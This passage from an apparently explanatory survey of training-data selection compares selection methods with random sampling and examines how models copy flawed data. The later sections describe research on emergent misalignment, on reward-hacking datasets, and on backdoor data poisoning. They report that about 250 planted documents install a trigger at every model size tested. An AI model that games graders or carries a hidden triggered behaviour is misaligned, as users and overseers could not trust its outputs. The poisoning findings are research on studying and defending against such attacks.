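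RDS+, the method that Ivison and colleagues recommend, requires no gradients. It runs each example through a language model and averages the hidden states h₁ to h_L, the lists of numbers that the model's last layer produces at each of the L tokens:

`embedding = Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ, with wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + L)`

Later tokens get more weight because their hidden states reflect more of the text. In a four-token example, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. RDS+ then computes the cosine similarity between every candidate and every target example. It cycles through the target examples, selecting the most similar remaining candidate for each, until the set is full. With eight target examples and a set of 10,000, it selects 1,250 candidates for each target, so no single target example can dominate the selection.

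### Six methods against five random draws

Researchers had tested most of these methods on small pools, often from a single source. Xia and colleagues tested six of them on two larger pools: OpenHermes 2.5, which has more than a million examples from 16 sources, and 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT. The methods were IFD, LESS, DiverseEvol, ZIP, plain cross-entropy loss, and SelectIT, which uses the model's own ratings and its confidence in them. They selected 10,000 examples with each method and drew five random samples of the same size for comparison. The table gives average scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following.

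| Model and pool | Random draws (mean) | Best method | Worst method | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, OpenHermes | 57.0–59.3 (58.1) | DiverseEvol, 59.6 | Cross-entropy, 54.0 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, OpenHermes | 51.6–54.0 (53.0) | DiverseEvol, 53.5 | Cross-entropy, 47.6 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2 7B, WildChat | 58.5–59.6 (59.2) | ZIP, 60.5 | LESS, 53.8 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, WildChat | 52.8–54.4 (53.4) | ZIP, 54.6 | SelectIT, 51.2 | 54.6 |

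No method beat random selection by more than a point in all four cases. ZIP came closest, scoring 0.7, 1.3 and 1.2 points above the random mean in three cases and 0.1 below it in the fourth, but it takes about a week to select 50,000 examples.

Xia and colleagues also report that no method was significantly better than random, but their test could hardly have detected a small gain. It pools scores from different benchmarks, and these scores range from about 30 to over 80, which hides a difference of one or two points. The comparison also put LESS at a disadvantage, because its target set was 1,000 random examples from the pool, while the method is meant for a specific task.

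The Qwen2 results on OpenHermes show why a single random draw is a poor baseline. The five random draws scored 57.0, 59.3, 58.3, 57.8 and 58.1, and ZIP scored 58.8. A researcher who had made only the first draw would report that ZIP beat random sampling, while one who had made only the second would report that it did worse.

The standard deviation of the five scores is 0.8. Suppose a method is no better than random selection, and its score varies just as much from run to run, with a roughly normal distribution. The difference between one run of the method and one random draw then has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √2, or about 1.1, so the method beats the random draw by more than a point 19% of the time. Averaging five random draws reduces this only to 13%, because the method's own score still comes from a single run. Averaging five runs of each reduces it to about 2%.

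Many published gains are about this size. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports that its method, which selects 10,000 examples, typically beats the best competing method by a relative 1% to 2% on a Qwen model. On a score of 58, that would be 0.6 to 1.2 points.

### Changing the budget, the benchmark and the bill

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested whether a selection method that works in one setting also works in similar ones. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B in more than 60 configurations, using four datasets and selecting 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples. Their methods were AlpaGasus-style ratings, IFD, taking the longest responses, and DEITA, which combines a quality score with a check that each new example differs from those already chosen.

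On AlpacaEval, where a model judges which of two responses is better, only DEITA consistently beat random selection. On Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks, IFD was the best method for choosing 5,000 examples but the worst for choosing 10,000.

The ranking also depended on the benchmark. Random selection did worst on MMLU but was competitive on the average of a wider group of tests. Methods that did well on AlpacaEval did not reliably do well on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit requirements such as a word limit. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) similarly found that IFD did better than DEITA on AlpacaEval but worse on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems.

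Selection can also cost more than it saves. Diddee and Ippolito estimated the price of scoring each dataset and of simply training on all of it:

| Dataset | ChatGPT ratings | IFD | DEITA | Training on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (15,000) | $4 | $32 | $10 | $5 |
| Alpaca (52,000) | $13 | $111 | $34 | $16 |
| Flan (88,000) | $21 | $188 | $57 | $29 |
| Evol (196,000) | $50 | $427 | $130 | $216 |

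IFD always cost more than full training, and DEITA did on three of the four datasets. The cost of scoring matters less for a team that will reuse the selected data many times or train a much larger model on it, because the team scores the data only once.

The scores did carry some information, however. Diddee and Ippolito also removed every example that any of the methods had favoured and drew random samples from the rest. These samples gave the worst results in most evaluations.

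### Selecting for known tasks

Ivison and colleagues found the clearest improvement over random selection. They tested nine approaches on pools of up to 5.8 million examples, selecting data for seven benchmarks that cover skills such as mathematics, code and chat. Their balanced random baseline takes equal numbers of examples from each source dataset where possible, and its scores are averages of three runs.

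| Selection | Model | Balanced random | RDS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 for each task, from 200,000 | Llama 2 7B | 42.2 | 46.4 |
| 10,000 for each task, from 5.8 million | Llama 2 7B | 41.1 | 50.5 |
| 326,000 for all tasks, from 5.8 million | Llama 2 7B | 47.5 | 50.9 |
| 939,000 for all tasks, from 4.8 million | Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7 | 76.1 |

RDS+ improved with a larger pool, which offers more close matches, whereas IFD's score fell from 38.7 to 35.8. The 326,000 selected examples did as well as the whole pool and beat a human-curated mixture of the same size.

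These gains depend on knowing roughly what the test will be. RDS+ used between 8 and 500 sample questions with answers from each benchmark. More than half of its 3.4-point lead with 326,000 examples came from GSM8K, a school mathematics test, where the score rose from 21.8 to 35.2. On MMLU and BBH it did slightly worse than random sampling. Ivison and colleagues also tried replacing the sample questions with ones from Arena Hard, a separate chat benchmark. RDS+ still scored 50.4 on the first pool, but only 67.3 on the newer pool in the table's last row, more than 7 points below random sampling.

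RDS+ must also score every example in the pool. The RDS+ paper estimates that scoring an example takes a third of the compute of training on it for two epochs. Selecting 326,000 examples from 5.8 million and training on them therefore takes as much compute as training on about 2.3 million random ones. The paper found that the extra compute was worthwhile only when selecting about this many examples or more. For a set of 10,000, scoring would use nearly all of the total compute.

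Later tests suggest that the best method depends on the pool. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) selected 500 to 10,000 examples for each of five tasks and compared them with three random draws. LESS did best on three tasks with data from the Tülu 2 collection, but RDS+ and an ordinary embedding model often matched or beat it with a newer pool from the Olmo 3 project. Targeted methods tended to help most with the smallest sets, and random selection caught up on several tasks as the sets grew. With only 24 units of data chosen for 12 tasks, the best methods in *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) clearly beat random selection.

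Nayak and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much the ideal subset can gain over a random one of size B. Leaving out constants, it is

`gain ≤ B^(−1/d) + B^(−1/2) + W(pool, target) + W(subset, target)`

where d is the number of dimensions of the embedding space, and W measures how far the examples in one set would have to move to match another. The first two terms shrink as B grows, because a larger random sample resembles the pool more closely. The distance between the pool and the target does not shrink, so selection can keep a large advantage if the pool is a poor match for the task. The proof assumes a much simpler loss than a language model has, so it explains the pattern better than it predicts any number. But it fits RDS+'s success with GSM8K, since about 71% of the 5.8 million examples came from a single general-purpose dataset.

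### Why random samples do well

A random sample keeps roughly the same mix as the pool. If 5% of the pool is translation, a random 1,000 examples will contain about 50 translation examples, and the chance of getting fewer than 36 is about 2%. Selecting by a score that rates translations poorly could remove them all.

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) measured this effect in *Rethinking Data Selection*. They fine-tuned two models on subsets of three multiple-choice datasets, chosen either at random or by one of five difficulty scores. Random selection was often best. They then grouped the examples into clusters and calculated how much each subset's spread over the clusters differed from the full dataset's. Larger differences went with lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. Part of this correlation probably comes from subset size, since larger subsets resemble the full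 data more closely and also train better models.

Choosing one example at random from each cluster did about as well as random selection on the three single-subject datasets. On 50,000 examples from the more varied Tülu 3 mixture, it did better in most comparisons. With 5% of the data, it scored higher than random selection on MMLU (62.6% versus 61.2%) but lower on HumanEval (31.8% versus 36.5%). With 25% of the data, it scored higher on both.

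Another reason is that scores measure things other than quality, as they do in web filters. Xia and colleagues found that IFD favoured short instructions, averaging only 42 tokens on OpenHermes, while cross-entropy favoured long responses to simple instructions. Applying the scores within clusters, so that every kind of example stayed in the set, raised cross-entropy's average by 3.2 points on Qwen2 and 4.9 on Llama 3. But none of the four methods modified this way reached the mean for random sampling on either model.

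Length was a useful score for Llama 3. Taking the longest examples from each cluster beat the random mean by 3.2 points on OpenHermes and 2.2 on WildChat, more than any of the elaborate methods did. For Qwen2, the same method made little difference on OpenHermes and was slightly worse than random on WildChat.

Finally, a curated pool leaves less for a filter to remove. A perfect filter raises the share of good examples by 30 percentage points if 30% of the pool is bad, but by only 3 points if 3% is bad. In the second case, a filter that also narrows the mix of tasks can easily do more harm than good. Many early successes came from filtering Alpaca, where ChatGPT rated fewer than one response in five at 4.5 or higher. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) also beat random subsets on Alpaca. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* reports its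 largest gains on noisier pools. On one of them, its 10,000 selected examples beat the full dataset by 4.9 points on Llama 3 and 3.3 on Qwen2.5.

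## What imitation does with errors in the data

No filter or selection method removes every flawed example, so model builders need to know how the remaining ones affect the model. The cross-entropy loss leads a model to repeat a flaw about as often as the data contains it, as in the earlier Python list example. In some experiments models did much better than that, while in others a little flawed data did far more harm than its share would suggest.

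### Copying in proportion

Suppose that a share ε of the answers to some kind of prompt is flawed, and that the model gives a flawed answer with probability a. Its average loss on this choice is

`L(a) = −(1 − ε) log(1 − a) − ε log a`

The slope of this function, (1 − ε)/(1 − a) − ε/a, is zero only when a equals ε. The loss is therefore lowest there, and the same holds for any number of possible answers. Let q be the distribution of answers to a prompt in the data, and p the model's distribution. The average loss is then

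`L = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)`

H(q), the entropy of the data, is the same for every model, and the KL divergence is zero only when p matches q exactly.

This result holds only if the model has enough capacity and data to learn q, its answers are random draws from its own probabilities, and the prompts are like those in the data. Also, q depends on the prompt, so a model that can tell two kinds of prompt apart copies a separate error rate for each. If 1% of the replies to neatly written Python questions are wrong, but 30% of the replies to misspelled ones are, the model learns to give worse answers to people who misspell. Most departures from proportional copying happen for one of these reasons.

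### Errors that lose a vote

People often run models at a low temperature. Sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the right answer has a probability of 0.7 and a single wrong answer has 0.3, a temperature of 0.5 raises the right answer's probability to 0.84, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it above 0.999.

The effect resembles a vote among the people who wrote the data. Suppose that five labellers answer the same yes-or-no questions, and that each is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others. A model that copies their answers at a temperature of 1 is right 70% of the time, like each of them. The majority answer is right with probability

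`0.7⁵ + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² = 0.84`

With eleven labellers, the majority vote's accuracy rises to 92%. But the vote helps only if the labellers make different mistakes. If three of five labellers always make the mistake of using a set to remove repeats from a Python list, a model trained to imitate all five gives that answer 60% of the time at temperature 1, and every time at a very low temperature.

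Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can't beat the best of its sources on average if the sources all contribute equally. To test low temperatures, they trained small language models on human chess games from the website Lichess, using only players rated below a cap, and had the models play against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a level of about 1500.

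Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points in an average position and by more than 5 in some, as expected if weak players mostly play sensibly but blunder at different moments. The model with a cap of 1500 did not surpass its players. Its training games had less varied moves, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' mistakes cancel out less well. They also stress that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), calls this error removal skill denoising and treats it as one of three ways to surpass the data, along with skill selection and skill generalization.

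### Strong models and weak labels

A vote can't explain how a model surpasses a single labeller whose mistakes are systematic. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this case at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. To measure success, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling, and calculated the performance gap recovered:

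`PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)`

If the weak model scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 recovered roughly that share on language tasks when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, its 2019 predecessor. An extra loss term that favours confident predictions raised the share recovered to nearly 80%. The method worked poorly for reward models, which predict which of two responses people will prefer.

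Burns and colleagues argue that the strong model already has good representations of the task from pretraining, so the labels only have to draw them out. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make a related idea exact for a simple student that fits a linear function of fixed features. They split the supervisor's squared error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. In the basic case,

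`supervisor's error = representable part + other part`

`student's error = floor + representable part`

where the floor is the error that the student would have with perfect labels. The student therefore beats its supervisor whenever the other part is larger than the floor. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but one leaves the student with an error of 3 and the other with an error of 6.

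The accuracy of a set of labels doesn't fully determine its value for training, because a student is most likely to copy errors that follow a pattern it can easily learn. Burns and colleagues warn that this could make human errors harder to avoid copying than those of a small model, because future models will probably have learned a great deal about how people think. *Trust Functions* (2026) adds that confidently wrong labels can make the student fail altogether when the test data differs from the training data. Selecting which weak labels to trust, as the paper proposes, nearly closes the performance gap with training on correct labels.

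### Wrong answers with sound working

The s1 team's fine-tuning on about a thousand reasoning traces worked even though their grader marked almost half of the answers wrong. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested how far this tolerance for errors goes. They took about 4,600 mathematical traces from the reasoning model QwQ, damaged them in different ways, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the original and damaged versions, and averaged the scores on four mathematics tests.

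| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |

(The paper's table gives 56.7% for the model without fine-tuning, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

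Training only on wrong answers kept about three-quarters of the gain, whereas shuffling the steps removed most of it. The results for digits would make sense if the model learns whichever digit appears most often. If a random digit from 0 to 9 replaces 70% of the digits, the right digit still appears 37% of the time, because 30% of the digits are unchanged and some replacements are right by chance. Each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. Once every digit is random, all ten are equally common and the model can't learn the right one from the data.

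In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with wrong final answers on several model families. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems and separated the 22,222 correct ones from the 25,778 incorrect ones. On mathematics tests, models trained on the incorrect solutions gained 94.7% as much as models trained on the correct ones. The two sets differ in difficulty as well as correctness, since incorrect solutions come disproportionately from hard problems, which may be more useful for training.

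The models did not simply memorise the wrong answers. Yu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on incorrect solutions, then tested it on the same problems. Its accuracy rose by 21.5 points to 34.6%, almost as high as the 36.4% from training on correct solutions.

This seems to contradict proportional copying, since every training answer was wrong. But the model learns one token at a time, and most of the tokens in a failed solution may be fine. Suppose that each training trace has 100 steps, exactly one of which contains a slip that spoils the answer. A model that slips at the same rate, once in 100 steps on average, still completes

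`0.99^100 = 37%`

of its solutions without a slip. It has copied the error rate per step faithfully, and yet it gets over a third of the answers right after training on none that were.

Discarding wrong answers can also remove useful examples. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered traces scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, while one trained on only the 421 traces with correct answers scored 43.3%. The filter had removed many of the longest attempts at hard problems, but the unfiltered set was also more than twice as large. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that traces ending in wrong answers, whether from the model being trained or a stronger one, could be better training data than correct human-written solutions. It attributes this partly to the traces being more like what the trained model would write anyway.

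A model can score well and still have copied flaws from its training data. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on school mathematics problems paired with reasoning traces from unrelated problems, so every trace was invalid. The models answered 82% of similar problems correctly but never produced a valid trace, which a builder who checked only the answers would have missed.

### Toxic text and later correction

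Even when a model copies a flaw in pretraining, the flawed data may make later correction easier. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, which made up 0% to 25% of the data. After pretraining, the models with a larger share of 4chan data wrote more toxic text, as expected from imitation.

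The models also became better at distinguishing toxic text from other text. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations were slightly more accurate for the model with 25% 4chan data than for the one with none, and a few parts of the model with 4chan data separated toxic text especially well. The researchers reduced toxicity by shifting the activations in those parts while the model wrote. After this correction, models with a moderate share of 4chan data were less toxic than the model trained only on clean text, but too large a share reversed the benefit.

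A likely reason is that a concept which appears rarely in the data shares its internal representation with unrelated concepts, so suppressing the rare concept also damages the others. This kind of overlap appeared in a toy model. The result may not extend to ordinary factual errors, because a model can learn a single direction for toxic posts, which have much in common, but probably not for unrelated false statements.

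### Narrow flaws with broad effects

The cross-entropy argument doesn't cover prompts unlike the training data, where flawed data has had some of its most surprising effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with insecure code and no warning. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this behaviour, none of which was in the training data, emergent misalignment.

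*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many characters, including malicious ones. The model can fit the bad advice by making a malicious character more likely, but that character also behaves badly in other contexts. They found evidence for this in an internal feature associated with toxic characters. Strengthening the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and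 colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activates similar features in open models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

When Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples, misalignment appeared only if at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic feature, however, was already more active at 5% bad data. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to almost eliminate the misalignment.

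Later studies suggest that emergent misalignment is real but less general than the first reports implied. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original study found a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions chosen to show the effect, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When they trained 12 open models on insecure code, only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became consistently more misaligned than copies trained on secure code. Misalignment usually appeared late in training, and in five of seven cases stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill.

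Other work questions how much of the effect comes from the bad content. In *Position* (2026), which argues that misalignment research needs stronger evidence, models fine-tuned on harmless data gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time when the data was about aesthetic preferences and 4.5% when it was about scatological ones. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure misalignment almost at once mainly because they differed in length from the bad ones. The same may be true of some other quick cures. Differences of this kind can't easily explain the results of Schreiber and Goldstein or of Wang and colleagues, because both teams used good data on the same subjects as a control.

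Flawed examples can cause broader misalignment even when they aren't harmful themselves. Taylor and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called School of Reward Hacks, in which an assistant games the scoring of low-stakes tasks. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, fine-tuning on it led to broader misalignment, though the effect was weak or absent in two smaller Qwen models. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, a study on the Alignment Forum, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on reward hacks that caused only minor harm. The model's rate of hacking on tasks where this would cause serious harm rose from 28% to 78%.

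### Flaws tied to a context

Mixing in good data seems to prevent emergent misalignment in ordinary chat, but a model can still be misaligned in settings that resemble the bad data. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), where half of the training data was ordinary chat, only one of six models became significantly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When the prompt asked for an answer in a format that resembled code, the rate was 22.3% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the one trained on 90%, so more than four times as much bad data made little difference.

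Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the training data, exploits the same dependence on context. The attacker can use it to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters to measure how much planted text a backdoor needs. They tested a simple, easily detected backdoor in which the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. About 250 planted documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

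The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet poisoning it took about the same number of documents. A model learns what follows in a given context, and clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so nearly all the documents that do contain it are flawed, however large the rest of the corpus is. The number of flawed documents matters because the model needs enough of them to learn the pattern. Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on number when fine-tuning. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. They did not test models above 13 billion parameters, so the number needed may not stay constant at the largest scales.

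Mixing bad examples with clean data can even strengthen their effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on examples from School of Reward Hacks, with an instruction that told the model its only goal was to pass the grading script. When the training data contained only these examples, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that instruction were misaligned, about the same as before training. When they made up only 20% of the data and the rest were normal answers under a normal instruction, the rate rose to 15.7% under the grading instruction but did not rise under the normal one.

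They found the same pattern in a small image classifier. When its training data included 500 mislabelled and visibly marked digits, the classifier misread 9.8% of marked test digits from other classes. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unmarked digits raised the error rate on those test digits to 60.5%.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression,

`flaw = a · task + b · trigger`

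where task and trigger are each 1 if present and 0 if absent. In the flawed examples, both are always present, so the data shows only that a + b = 1. Training can then put most of the weight on a, which ties the flaw to the training task and has little effect on other questions. Clean examples of the same task have no trigger and no flaw, so they show that a = 0. That leaves b = 1, and the trigger now produces the flaw on other tasks too. Unrelated clean data does not have this effect, because it provides no such contrast. An audit that tests each dataset separately could therefore pass both the flawed examples and the clean ones.

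When errors are scattered and have nothing in common, the best default estimate is that the model will copy them in proportion to their share of the data. The harm tends to be smaller than this estimate if the errors contradict one another or if most of each flawed example is sound, and it is greater if a shared feature sets the flawed examples apart or if they fit a character the model learned in pretraining. A builder who audits a dataset should therefore count its errors and look for what they have in common.

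## Choosing tasks for reinforcement learning

A model can learn nothing from an RL task that has a clear prompt and a correct grader, because it learns from differences in the scores of its own attempts. Whether the scores differ depends on how hard the task is for the model at that stage of training. Choosing tasks therefore resembles pruning a dataset by difficulty, except that the difficulty changes during training and takes many attempts to measure.

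### What a group of attempts teaches

Many RL runs on language models use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model makes G attempts at a task and receives the rewards r₁ to r_G. GRPO then gives attempt i the advantage

`Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G)) / std(r₁ … r_G)`

where std is the standard deviation. The update makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage has more effect.

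Suppose two of eight attempts at the Python list problem pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one has −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The rewards then do not change the model, although the lab has paid for eight attempts.

If a task's pass rate is p and the reward is 0 or 1, the variance of the reward is

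`E[r²] − E[r]² = p − p² = p(1 − p)`

The variance of a pass/fail reward is p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that pass. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%. The average size of the advantages in a group is 2p(1 − p), so it is also largest for tasks with middling pass rates. GRPO reduces this difference between tasks by dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation, which makes their average size 2√(p(1 − p)). For a group with 2% passes, the average size is 8% of its maximum before the division and 28% after. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this extra weight on nearly solved and nearly hopeless questions among the biases of GRPO.

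A group contains both passes and failures with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Pass rate | Reward variance | Mixed group with 8 attempts | Mixed group with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1% | 6% |
| 2% | 0.020 | 15% | 73% |
| 10% | 0.090 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.250 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 0.090 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 98% | 0.020 | 15% | 73% |

Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. These two rules roughly agree. At a pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^64, or 73%, in 64 attempts and 92% in 128. A lab that can run only eight attempts per task needs easier tasks.

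A pass rate of zero may mean that a task is very hard or that it is impossible. One founder would accept such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer. Another interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, so that the hardest become learnable as the model improves. He or she would drop a task once its pass rate reached about 70%. The variance at 70% is still 0.21, so the reason for dropping the task is probably that harder ones will stay useful for longer.

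### Filtering during training

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an RL system from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows how quickly tasks stop being useful for training. As training went on, the model solved a growing share of prompts on every attempt, which left fewer prompts to learn from in each batch. The system therefore uses dynamic sampling: it keeps drawing prompts, discards those whose attempts all pass or all fail, and updates the model only when the batch is full of prompts with mixed results.

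A model trained from Qwen2.5-32B scored 42% on AIME 2024 without dynamic sampling and 50% with it. This was the largest gain from any of the team's five changes to GRPO, though the team tested each change only in combination with the earlier ones. The extra attempts did not lengthen training much, because the model needed fewer updates.

Dynamic sampling may not help in every setting. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling with eight attempts per prompt improved the quantity that training maximises but not accuracy, and it used more compute. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter discards the hardest prompts along with the useless ones. With DAPO's 16 attempts, a prompt with a 2% pass rate has only a 28% chance of being kept. This biases training towards problems of medium difficulty, so *Reinforce-Ada* proposes adapting the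 number of attempts to each prompt.

Filtering prompts by their pass rates from earlier in the run could take less compute, but *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) points out that these rates become outdated as the model learns. Its method first filters prompts by their history, then checks the remaining prompts against the current model before generating full attempts. A text filter avoids both problems because it scores each page only once, and the score stays the same throughout training.

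### From thousands of problems to one

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, looked for the most useful problems by recording how the model's reward on each one changed during training. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,523 competition problems, then gave problem i the score

`sᵢ = 1 − Σₖ (rᵢₖ − r̄ₖ)² / Σₖ (1 − r̄ₖ)²`

where rᵢₖ is the problem's average reward in epoch k and r̄ₖ is the average over all problems. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1. A problem that the model always solves scores exactly 0, because the two sums are equal. If the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 over four epochs, a problem that always gets a well-formatted wrong answer scores about −1.5. The 1,389 problems that scored above 0.6 were those on which the model improved at roughly its overall pace.

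| Training problems | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average with AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 52.4% | 40.5% |
| 1,389 at random | 25.8% | 66.0% | 49.4% |
| 1,389 selected | 32.5% | 78.0% | 58.1% |
| All 8,523 | 32.5% | 76.6% | 57.0% |

Training on the selected problems scored 8.7 points higher than training on random ones, a far larger gain than most selection methods achieve in instruction tuning, though the comparison used only one random draw. The method also requires a training run on the full set, so it saves compute only in later runs. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on the s1 and LIMO examples, and it averaged 38.0% and 45.7%, respectively. They conclude that RL makes better use of scarce data in small models. However, they chose their problems for this model, while the other two sets were built for one with 32 billion parameters.

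Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, ranked 1,209 problems by how much the model's accuracy on each varied during a first training run. They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the top-ranked problem alone. Training on other single high-ranking problems also improved accuracy. The best single problem raised the model's MATH500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on all 1,209. The model's average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the full set.

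The phrase "one example" understates the amount of training. Each step used 128 copies of the problem with eight attempts at each, so the model made over a million attempts. Its accuracy on the problem came close to 100% within 100 steps, yet its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps. Rare failures may explain part of this. At a pass rate of 99%, about ten of the 128 groups would still contain a failure. The training also included a bonus for varied output, which helps such failures keep occurring. Without the bonus, the gains largely stopped after about 150 steps.

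Repeating tasks in RL may do less harm than repeating data in pretraining, because the model writes new attempts each time it returns to a task. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that when problems are scarce, performance depends mainly on the total amount of training rather than the number of distinct problems, so moderate reuse works well.

### Did the model learn any mathematics?

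These results may show only that RL can draw out abilities the model already has, as LIMA did with fine-tuning. The top-ranked problem is to find the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. Before any RL training, the model usually got every step right except the last, a cube root, and it matched the answer key in 6% of attempts. About two in five groups of eight attempts would therefore have contained at least one success from the start.

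The choice of problem also mattered less than the headline result suggests. Wang and colleagues trained a model on each of 14 problems separately, and 12 of them raised its MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points. The other two, which the model almost never got right, raised it by 18 and 9 points. Even the bonus for varied output, which contains no information about mathematics, raised the score by 27 points without any reward for correct answers.

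Before this training, the model sometimes repeated a meaningless word instead of giving a final answer. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to fixing such format failures, whether they trained on one problem or on all 1,209. Training on some problems, including the one about the sail, also brought clear gains beyond these fixes.

Models without such easy gains improved less. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the sail problem raised its average from 17.5% to 19.0%, and training on the full set raised it only to 19.8%. A small Qwen model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 gained 6.9 points from one problem and 10.5 from sixteen, and the full set had a larger advantage than it had for the other models. More problems seem to help once the easy gains are gone.

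*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that, in several subjects, training on a single problem designed to combine several sciences gave better results than training on larger datasets. The training could also have drawn out skills the model already had. None of these experiments shows that one task can teach a model something it could not already nearly do.

### Better selection or more variety

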